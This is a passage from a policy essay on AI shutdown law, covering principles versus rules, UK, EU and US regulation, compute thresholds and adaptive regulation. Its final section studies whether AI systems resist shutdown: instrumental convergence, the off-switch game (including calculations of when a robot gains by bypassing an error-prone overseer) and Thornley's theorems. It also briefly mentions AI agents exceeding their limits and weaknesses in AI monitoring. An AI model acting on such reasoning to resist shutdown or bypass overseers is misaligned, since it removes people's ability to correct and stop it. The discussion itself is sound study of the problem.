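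A principle could instead require whoever runs an AI system to be able to stop it, and to bring it and whatever depends on it to a safe state, quickly enough to prevent serious harm. Taking the service offline might be enough for a simple chatbot, but the operator of an agent that handles payments would also have to revoke its credentials and reverse unfinished transactions. If chips that need permission to run became reliable, a regulator could start to expect them in the most dangerous uses without the legislature having to amend the law.

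This duty would also apply to the mid-sized firm in the Brown University example, which the AI Kill Switch Act probably would not cover. The firm might still fail to meet the duty because it had no complete record of its agent's access, but a regulator could have asked for that record before anything went wrong.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list readiness to withdraw a model rapidly among the measures against misuse. They recommend that requirements on misuse stay "quite abstract" because the best techniques will probably change. They suggest that standards bodies set objectives, such as how well a model must resist attempts to bypass its safeguards, and let developers choose the method.

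Other parts of a shutdown law should be rules. In an emergency, officials need to know whom to call, and the company needs to know how to tell a real order from a fake one. The law can also easily specify how often a company must test its switch. These details would remain useful even if engineers completely changed how they stop a system.

A broad duty can also conceal a decision that legislators have avoided. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer stop every copy. If publishing them breaches the duty, the law in effect bans open-weight models, and if it doesn't, the law leaves out the systems that are hardest to stop. A regulator could choose either reading, but the choice is important enough that a legislature should make it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) treats irreversible release as a gap in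 British law separate from the lack of a power to halt a model's deployment.

### When principles should become rules

Schuett and colleagues treat rules and principles as the ends of a spectrum and place each requirement on it separately. They also distinguish three levels of law, each more specific than the one above. A statute might require developers to keep risks acceptable, a regulation might require them to test for dangerous capabilities, and a technical standard might describe how to run the tests. Regulators can often revise their own rules faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but technical standards may also be slow to change because many parties have to agree.

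How specific a requirement should be depends on how well people understand the risk, whether they know what would reduce it, how much companies need certainty, and how closely companies' interests match the public's. The best choice to fill in the detail is someone who has the necessary expertise, can update the requirement easily, has no strong reason to weaken it, and answers to a higher authority.

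The chapter applies these questions to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023. Requirements to report information about models can already be quite specific, because officials know roughly what they want and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. Requirements to test models for dangerous capabilities should stay general, because the methods for drawing out everything a model can do are immature, and what works on one model may not work on another.

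Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision by regulators and independent experts, and then probably moving towards rules as good practice emerges. They don't share the view that the law's content should stay open indefinitely. The two positions are compatible if the statute keeps its general wording while the regulations under it become more detailed.

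Nuclear regulation in the United States moved in the opposite direction. Regulators began with detailed requirements, which were burdensome and did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. From the 1990s they relied more on principles. According to the chapter, an important difference from AI is that the first nuclear regulators knew more than the industry did, because the military had developed the technology.

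The recommendation for AI depends on seven assumptions, and according to the chapter, rules might be better if some of them are wrong. The most important assumption is probably that regulators can judge a company's safety measures more easily than they can design them. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, which gives this some support. But METR employs specialists, and a new government agency might not be able to hire many.

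Another assumption is that safety practices are too immature to write into rules. This was more clearly true of shutdown in 2024 than it is now. OpenAI has since built Control Room, and a regulator could reasonably consider requiring other developers' switches to fail closed, as Control Room does. But one company's design is still a weak basis for a rule, especially one that would apply to companies with different computer systems.

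The chapter also assumes that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty because they are few and rich. Small companies may not be able to, and the chapter recommends lighter requirements for most AI systems. A shutdown duty that applied to every operator would need to be much lighter for a shop with a customer-service chatbot than for a developer training a frontier model.

### Britain's principles without a duty

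In March 2023 the British government proposed five principles for AI: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and the ability to contest a decision and obtain redress. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, describes them as nonbinding. The government asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and broadcasting, to apply the principles in their own fields, and did not create a new regulator for AI.

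This let companies deal with regulators they already knew. But the law firm White & Case notes that different regulators may interpret the same principle differently. A company selling one system to hospitals and banks could get two different answers about what fairness requires.

Britain had good reason to begin with broad principles. Experts still disagree about what risks AI poses, how likely they are and how to reduce them, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). But the government never made the principles binding. Labour promised legislation for the most powerful models after winning the 2024 election, yet the programme it announced in May 2026 contained no AI bill (SCL, *King's Speech 2026*, 2026). The following month, a minister told the House of Lords that a Regulating for Growth Bill would let businesses test products in "sandboxes", supervised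 trials under modified rules (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Two parliamentary committees have since found the arrangement inadequate. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the law "patchy and confused" in September and found that no single body coordinates the regulators. It also objected that powerful developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even when those businesses are less able to prevent harm. A shutdown duty would have the same problem if developers could assign it by contract to customers who couldn't carry it out.

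In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models, is not a regulator and relies on companies' cooperation. The committee suggested a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside targeted laws, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also listed the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds as a gap. These need to be defined alongside the duty, which would be hard to enforce until someone decides how much risk is acceptable.

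Ministers have given different signals about what comes next. In October, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Later that month, Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described a clause the government had added to a cybersecurity bill that would give it very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. The clause is also general, but in a different way, because it expands officials' powers without telling companies what they must do.

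In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). This worry applies most clearly to a law that makes companies wait for approval. A broad duty would delay a release less, though a company unsure of its liability might still release its model elsewhere first.

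The British experience is poor evidence against binding principles, because Britain has not tried them on frontier AI. It does show that general wording keeps up with technology only if someone applies it and companies face consequences for ignoring it.

### Banks before and after 2008

British financial regulation is a better test because its principles were binding. The Financial Services Authority, the main regulator from 2001 to 2013, had a short list of principles that required firms, for example, to act with integrity, keep adequate financial resources and treat customers fairly. It also had thousands of pages of rules, but in April 2007 it announced that it would rely more on principles and on the results firms achieved.

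Five months later, customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that had depended on short-term borrowing from financial markets. The authority's own review found that too few staff had supervised the bank directly and that managers had not checked their work properly. The bank had a duty to keep adequate resources throughout, but the authority had not checked closely enough whether it was doing so.

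In March 2009 Hector Sants, chief executive of Britain's Financial Services Authority, said that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". The authority began to supervise firms more intrusively and question their business plans, and introduced more detailed requirements on how much cash and easily sold assets banks must hold.

The crisis does not show that rules would have done better. Northern Rock had met the detailed requirements for capital, the cushion that absorbs a bank's losses, but those requirements did little to address its dependence on short-term borrowing. Banks also failed in the United States, where regulators relied more heavily on detailed rules. The stronger lesson from Northern Rock is that an understaffed or overly trusting regulator will do more damage under principles than under rules, because principles leave more to its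 judgement.

The same lesson is much older than financial regulation. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), recalled that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The AI Security Institute has made a much better start, with over a hundred technical experts, but they would need legal powers to enforce a shutdown duty.

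Companies can also interpret a principle in their own favour. A developer might decide that its shutdown system is fast enough because a faster one would be expensive. Schuett and colleagues accept that developers' interests differ from the public's, but say it is unclear whether this favours rules or principles, since companies can exploit rules too. They cite Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. A duty not to deceive regulators would have been harder to evade this way.

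Another British case shows that a regulator can apply general principles even where detailed rules exist. Banks had sold loan insurance to millions of customers, many of whom did not need it or could not claim on it. When the regulator told the banks to review past sales against its general principles, their trade association went to court, arguing that the sales should be judged by the specific rules on selling insurance instead. The High Court rejected the challenge in 2011, and the industry eventually paid more than £38 billion in compensation.

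Customers gained from that ruling, but it also shows why people who want predictable law worry about principles, since a bank could follow the specific rules and learn years later that it had still broken a principle. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by reviewing a developer's shutdown system in advance and telling the developer whether it is adequate, but this again requires staff who understand the system.

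Principles also tend to accumulate detailed guidance. Since 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the old regulator's successors, has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. The duty fits in a sentence, but the authority published more than 100 pages of guidance to explain it. This is better than putting all the detail in the statute, but companies still have to read the guidance and keep up with changes to it.

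### Who writes the details in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties broadly, and a separate code of practice explains how a company can meet them. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about 1,000 participants. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

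The code's safety chapter is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommend. Each company writes its own safety framework and decides how much risk is acceptable, but it must always assess four risks, including loss of control. The reporting requirements are much more exact. A company has two days to make a first report of a serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

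Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are mandatory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. This leaves room for better methods, but officials may have to assess several approaches with a limited staff.

For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the detail is supposed to come from technical standards. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025. The standards were to cover human oversight, including the stop button that Article 14 requires. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, partly because companies did not yet have standards to follow.

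The Act's general wording had not become outdated, but companies and officials did not want to apply it without detailed standards. The general wording had saved legislators work, much of which standards bodies then had to do. A general duty can take as long to take effect as a detailed rule if nobody will apply it until a standard exists.

Delegation also gives power to the people who write the standards. If a company follows an approved European standard, officials presume that it has met the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Taking part in standards committees requires time and technical staff, which large companies can spare more easily than charities or small firms. The capture that Sacks fears from legislation could therefore happen in a committee, which gets much less public attention than a legislature.

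Large companies do have knowledge that the committees need. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, with governments building on the standards and practices already emerging in industry but keeping authority over the requirements. Without that authority, companies would largely be setting the requirements for their own tests. Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators keep the power to decide whether following a standard counts as complying with the law, and that regulators do more of the drafting where industry dominates a standards body.

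People may also have to pay to read the standards, because the bodies that write them hold the copyright and sell copies. This conflicts with Fuller's requirement that law be public. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about toy safety that the European standards at issue were part of EU law, and that the public interest in reading them outweighed the objections to disclosure.

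## The case for rules built to be revised

Whoever fills in the details of a broad duty also has to keep them current, and Europe's standards bodies have struggled to produce even a first version of theirs. Supporters of adaptive regulation want legislators to decide in advance who will revise a requirement, when and on what grounds, so that it can change without a new statute each time. Companies would then know how a rule will be revised, even if they couldn't predict what it will require in five years. This partly answers Fuller's complaint about unstable law.

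Training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model, is a good test of the case for revisable rules. Several laws set thresholds for it, and few specialists expect the current thresholds to last.

### What the European threshold measures

The EU AI Act's duties on "systemic risk" apply only to general-purpose models about as capable as the most advanced ones. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so *Article 51* presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The threshold counts all the operations used in training, regardless of how fast the chips are.

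Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, give a simple way to estimate it:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of weights the model uses at each step, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. A more detailed calculation differs by about 6%.

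This measure suits regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design. Training on this scale is also expensive, so most small firms stay below the threshold. The threshold is only a first filter, because a company above it can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

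### Why the number ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the low end, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026. To keep catching it, a regulator would have to cut the computing threshold by two-thirds every year.

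But developers have mostly used these savings to train bigger models. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. A regulator who wanted to catch only the most advanced models would have to raise the threshold at about the same rate. If compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, after three years that threshold would be more than 1,700 times higher than one that started at the same level and was lowered to match efficiency gains.

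Legislators therefore have to decide what the number is for, as well as how to revise it. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and leaving other laws to cover older capabilities that have become cheap. This keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but a capability can remain dangerous after it stops being new.

An unchanged threshold covers more models each year, as Dickinson and Frazier warned. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 public models that probably exceeded 10²⁵ operations. Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶, would help only for a while. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the group projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The estimates for 2027 ranged from about 10 to 80, depending mainly on investment.

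Changing a threshold's number also can't correct a poor choice of what to count. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it do more computing at inference, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold counts this computing. Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that companies report their own training figures and regulators have no independent technical means of checking them. The think tank CERRE (2025) objects more fundamentally that relying on a single number abandons the AI Act's original technology-neutral approach.

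### Who may change the threshold

Article 51 of the EU AI Act directs the European Commission to amend the threshold by "delegated acts" when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change limited parts of a law without passing a new one, although the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block it. The Act calls the threshold "initial" and says officials should adjust it over time.

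The Commission came under pressure to raise the threshold even before the duties began to apply. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice's safety chapter had assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to use its powers. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own firms. Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10²⁶.

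In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change two months later. *Beyond Training* still listed 10²⁵ as the figure in force in September.

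Delegated powers typically fail this way because they let officials act quickly without requiring them to act, and "when necessary" leaves the timing to them. The European Commission hardly lacked advice, since it has a scientific panel whose expertise includes measuring compute. It may have had good reasons to wait before updating the threshold, such as giving companies a stable figure while enforcement began, but the threshold still became outdated.

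Erben and colleagues compare three ways to make updating more reliable. A formula could set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run without any further decision, but leading companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose. Reviews on fixed dates are more predictable, but companies can time their training around them, and a breakthrough may come just after one. An expert body could watch the field continuously. Erben and colleagues lean towards this method, with formal reviews twice a year, though it requires the most staff. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers were about to begin, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts behind the code had asked for 100 people in the EU's AI safety unit.

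California gives its officials less power. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places further duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Only the legislature can change them. This keeps elected politicians responsible for the law's scope, but they can ignore the department's advice.

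| Law | Main threshold | Who can change it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | When necessary |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Legislature, after official advice | Advice due yearly |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $100 million of computing and $500 million in revenue | Secretary of Homeland Security | Within 90 days, then yearly |

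### Yearly redefinition in the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would go furthest. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that, the Secretary of Homeland Security "shall update by rule" the definitions of the companies and technology it covers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI capabilities relevant to national security, what the technology can do, how companies deploy it, and how they make the weights available. The secretary may add any other factor that seems relevant.

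Read literally, the wording would require the secretary to change the definitions every year, even if they were working well. The European law requires an update only when necessary. Congress probably intended a yearly review and could easily say so.

The bill also sets almost no limits on the changes. A secretary could raise the revenue test to $10 billion, which would leave few companies covered, or remove it and cover thousands. The only firm limit is the exemption for non-commercial use, and it may be misplaced, since the secretary could not bring a non-profit laboratory within the law even if it published the weights of a dangerous model.

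The yearly update covers only those two definitions, not the definition of a "covered incident". This limit is sensible because officials should not be able to widen their own emergency powers. But the definition of an incident is one of the weakest parts of the bill, and correcting it would take another act of Congress.

The cost test already adjusts in part as chips improve, because the same money buys more operations. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $100 million buys 50 million hours and about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which falls between the European and Californian thresholds. Epoch AI estimated that spending on hardware for the largest training run was roughly tripling each year, while the run's compute grew 4.6-fold. If both trends lasted three years, the largest run would cost 27 times as much and use nearly 100 times as many operations.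 A threshold in dollars would therefore also fall behind, though more slowly than one in operations.

The new definitions and the rules on shutdown capability are both due at the first deadline, after 90 days, so a company near the threshold might not learn that the law covers it until its duties begin. Publishing the definitions first would give the company time to prepare.

### Sunset clauses and compulsory reviews

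A law with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters get it renewed, so a mistake cannot survive just because nobody repeals it. This addresses much of the worry that early AI laws will last for decades.

Legislators often renew laws that have expiry dates with few changes, or make them permanent. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave American investigators new surveillance powers, and Congress set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. By then agencies had come to rely on the powers, much as Collingridge would have predicted.

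A useful law can also expire by accident. A 2015 law protects American companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks. It had wide support, but it lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress was deadlocked over government spending. Congress revived it in November. If a shutdown power lapsed the same way, officials might be without it during an attack.

A compulsory review is safer, because the law stays in force while officials examine it. The experts who drafted Europe's code recommended reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases. But reviews can run late or change nothing. The law required the US Environmental Protection Agency to review its ozone limit every five years. After revising the limit in 1997, the agency didn't complete its next review until 2008, and only after campaign groups had sued.

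### Laws that wait for a condition

Legislators can also pass a law now but have its duties take effect only when something measurable happens. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws*, an article for the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online Digest, describes three versions. A trigger switches a duty on at a set point, while a sliding scale makes it gradually stricter. A decision tree contains different laws for different futures. For instance, one branch might raise unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich if AI destroyed many jobs, and another might improve sick leave if AI created jobs.

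Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, argues that this would let politicians act before they know which forecast is right. AI companies would also know in advance how the law would respond to their progress. Some have already made voluntary "if-then" commitments to add safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous capability. Skladany would make these commitments public, universal and enforceable. For example, a shutdown law could require a developer to install and test a switch that fails closed before deploying any model able to copy itself to other machines.

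Unemployment insurance shows how a trigger can go wrong. An American programme that dates from 1970 extends benefits in a state when its unemployment rate is both high and well above the level of the previous two years. The drafters had pictured a short recession, but after the 2008 financial crisis unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer rising by that measure. States were about to lose the extra benefits while many people were still out of work, so in December 2010 Congress let them compare the rate with the previous three years instead.

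AI triggers would be harder to write, because nobody has decades of data on AI capabilities and developers run many of the tests themselves. A company could test half-heartedly to avoid a legal duty. Skladany also weakens his claim about stability by writing that legislators could always change adaptive laws as technology develops. Companies would then have to predict both when a trigger would be met and whether legislators would change the law.

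The European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties until it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with a final date in case they never were. Parliament and national governments both pressed for fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. Tying the duties to standards also created a bad incentive, since companies take part in standards committees and could have delayed their own duties by working slowly.

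### Sandboxes

Regulators often lack the evidence to revise a rule well. Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 2* describes regulatory sandboxes as a way to get it. In a sandbox, companies test a product on real users for a limited time, under relaxed rules, while officials watch and learn what safeguards it needs.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox for financial technology in 2016. It accepted 24 of the 69 firms that applied to the first round, and about 90% of the firms that completed a test continued towards a wider launch. These figures suggest the sandbox helped businesses, but they don't show that the regulator wrote better rules or that customers were safer. A sandbox can easily become a service for the firms inside it. Those firms also volunteered and knew officials were watching, so other firms may behave differently.

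Sandboxes could help answer some questions about shutdown. A hospital could switch off a scheduling model on a quiet afternoon, with inspectors present, to see whether staff could manage without it. Frontier agents are riskier to test this way because the trial's limits protect outsiders only if the agent stays within them. OpenAI's agents did not stay within their limits before the Hugging Face break-in.

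### Soft law that hardens

Officials can also let companies and professional bodies try out a practice before making it compulsory. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant argues that soft law is easier to experiment with, can cross borders, and can acquire force without a statute. Leading journals, for example, refuse to publish stem-cell research that ignores agreed standards. If a company ignores an established practice, a court may hold it liable for the resulting harm, and an insurer may refuse to cover it.

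Frontier safety policies have partly followed this path. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs voluntarily in 2023, 16 companies promised governments similar policies at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and in 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish them. Legislators could see what such documents looked like before requiring them, but they also kept the industry's approach of having each company write its own policy.

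Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez examined 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised. Marchant also accepts that companies are less likely to follow guidelines that reduce their profits, as guidelines on shutdown would.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a further step in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw a licence from any that failed. The methods could then change as fast as the private regulators learned, while elected officials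 kept control of the goals.

In 2025 a California bill, SB 813, proposed a voluntary version in which the state would license private bodies to certify AI models. As introduced, the bill offered certified developers a defence against some lawsuits.

Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 crisis, American rules relied on credit ratings from a few recognised agencies, and the firms selling securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. The agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark rely on government supervision to stop regulators from competing on leniency in a similar way. Supervision works best when failures are frequent enough to measure. If a disaster happens once in 20 years, a careless regulator may look as good as a careful one for most of that time.

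Shutdown is easier to check than most safety practices because inspectors can test it without waiting for a disaster. They can order an unannounced drill and time how long the company takes to reach a safe state. A licensed regulator whose clients repeatedly failed government drills could lose its licence before anyone was hurt.

### Power, planning and lobbying

Critics of all these devices worry about who controls the revisions. A secretary who can decide each year which companies the law covers could favour friends or punish opponents. Defenders answer that rulemaking normally requires an agency to publish a proposal, answer comments and give reasons that a court can review. These safeguards work better when the statute has a clear purpose that a judge can test the agency's reasons against. The AI Kill Switch Act would be safer if Congress stated such a purpose and let the secretary move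 each threshold only within set limits.

Frequent revision also makes planning harder, since a large training run typically takes two to six months. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall. Legislators could go further and apply each change only to training that starts after the announcement, but the new rule would then not cover a dangerous model already in training.

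Deadlines are another weak point, since officials may miss them. If the secretary failed to update the definitions in the AI Kill Switch Act, the original thresholds would still apply. But companies would have no duty to maintain a switch until the secretary issued the shutdown rules, because the bill creates that duty only through those rules. Congress could fix this by writing a basic duty into the statute and letting the department refine it.

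Lawmakers can also postpone a deadline instead of revising the law. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, amended the AI Act with the stated aim of simplifying it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it mostly delayed deadlines and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The European Union also gave the Commission until August 2027 to adopt delegated acts on duties that overlap with older product-safety laws. This adds to the Commission's work, and the Commission has already been slow to update one number.

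Every revision also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rules. Advocates reply that a narrow question, such as where to set a threshold, gives lobbyists less to influence than reopening a whole statute. This argument is persuasive when officials have to follow published criteria, but weaker for the AI Kill Switch Act, whose open-ended list of factors would let a lobbyist argue for almost any definition.

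### What American courts allow

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so Congress cannot give an agency unlimited authority to make law and must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court has applied this test leniently, and since 1935 it has not struck down a statute for giving the executive branch too much discretion. In June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, it upheld a law that lets a federal agency decide how much telecommunications companies pay into a subsidy fund.

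Other rulings have narrowed what agencies can do with vague statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court required clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, but accepted that Congress can expressly ask an agency to define a term. The AI Kill Switch Act does that, so modest updates would probably survive a legal challenge. A secretary who used the clause to cover every business with a chatbot would have a much weaker case.

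Congress also cannot copy Europe's main check on delegated acts, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote. To overturn a secretary's definition, both chambers would have to pass a measure and then either get the president's signature or override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber. A president will rarely sign a measure overturning a rule that a member of his own cabinet has just made, so American legislators have more reason than European ones to set the limits at the start.

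## Whether AI systems accept being shut down

A law can require a company to keep a kill switch, and an agency can revise the details every year, but neither ensures that an AI system will stop. If systems resist shutdown, companies may be unable to meet a legal duty to be able to stop them. Some shutdown methods, such as revoking a model's credentials or cutting off inference, don't depend on its cooperation. Telling an agent to stop is the least disruptive method, because a cooperative agent can finish or undo a half-completed step. An agent that resisted might also hide what it was doing, so nobody would think to use the other methods.

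The evidence comes from mathematical arguments about idealised agents and from tests of commercial language models. Researchers in both fields use words such as "prefer" and "resist" to describe patterns of behaviour. In this sense, a system prefers an outcome if it reliably acts to bring that outcome about, whether or not it has feelings.

### Why a system with a goal might resist

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation is a useful step towards almost any goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains that even a robot that is otherwise indifferent between life and death must avoid death if dying would keep it from its goal. Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, puts it more briefly: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point, arguing that some intermediate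 aims help with a wide range of final goals, so very different systems could end up pursuing the same ones. This idea is called instrumental convergence.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that a system may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want. Staying on may help a robot fetch coffee, but ignoring its owner's order to stop conflicts with respecting what the owner wants, and the argument doesn't show which goal would take priority. A catastrophe would also frustrate many goals, so a system with those goals would have reason to accept a shutdown that prevented the catastrophe.

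Mathematical versions of the argument rely on counting possible goals. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) assume that training is equally likely to produce any set of goals that fits how the system behaved in training. In a new situation, being off is a single outcome while staying on can lead to many, so most of those sets of goals favour staying on. Thorstad rejects the assumption because trained systems apply what they have learned to new situations. For example, a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that a result about most possible goals reveals little about how a particular agent will behave.

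These are good objections to the claim that any trained system will resist being shut down by default, but they don't show that developers now train models to accept shutdown. Thorstad agrees that exposing models to more shutdown requests in training could improve safety.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which a machine would have reason to keep its off switch working. In their game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act without consulting the human. It can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

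Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | Nothing happens | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect overseer | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 | 8 |

Waiting for the human is best because the human stops the action only when it is harmful, which the robot could not have worked out alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever, given the robot's information, the action could be either helpful or harmful.

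Real overseers make mistakes. If the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting yields an expected 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e*, which simplifies to 8 − 12*e*. When *e* is one-third, this falls to 4, the same as the robot would get by bypassing the overseer. If the overseer errs more often than that, the robot does better by not waiting.

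The robot's confidence matters too. If it were 98% sure that the action was worth +10, acting would yield 9.4 and waiting 9.8 − 10.2*e*, so an error rate of about 4% would be enough to justify bypassing the human. If it were certain, any chance of a mistaken stop would justify doing so. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

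A machine should sometimes ignore the person using it. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. But developers usually want a system to accept shutdown even when it is confident that they are wrong, and they will often be wrong in an emergency. OpenAI expects its staff to pause a suspect job unless they can establish that the alarm is false. Some of those pauses will prove unnecessary, and each unnecessary pause counts as an error by the overseer in the off-switch game.

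The game also assumes that the machine's overriding aim is to serve the person holding the switch, which is much of what developers are trying to achieve. Developers did not build current language models this way, so the game is more useful as a guide to design than as a prediction about those models.

### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley drops the assumption that the agent is trying to serve anyone. Thornley imagines an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to block it or try to press it. The problem is to design an agent that leaves the button alone, shuts down when someone presses it, and is otherwise good at its job. The paper's three theorems suggest that these requirements conflict.

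According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to block it, and one that prefers the opposite will try to press it. The main assumptions sound innocent:

- The agent thinks at least one step ahead.
- Its preferences are consistent. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C, and adding another option doesn't change its ranking of the first two.
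- It prefers a higher chance of getting what it prefers.
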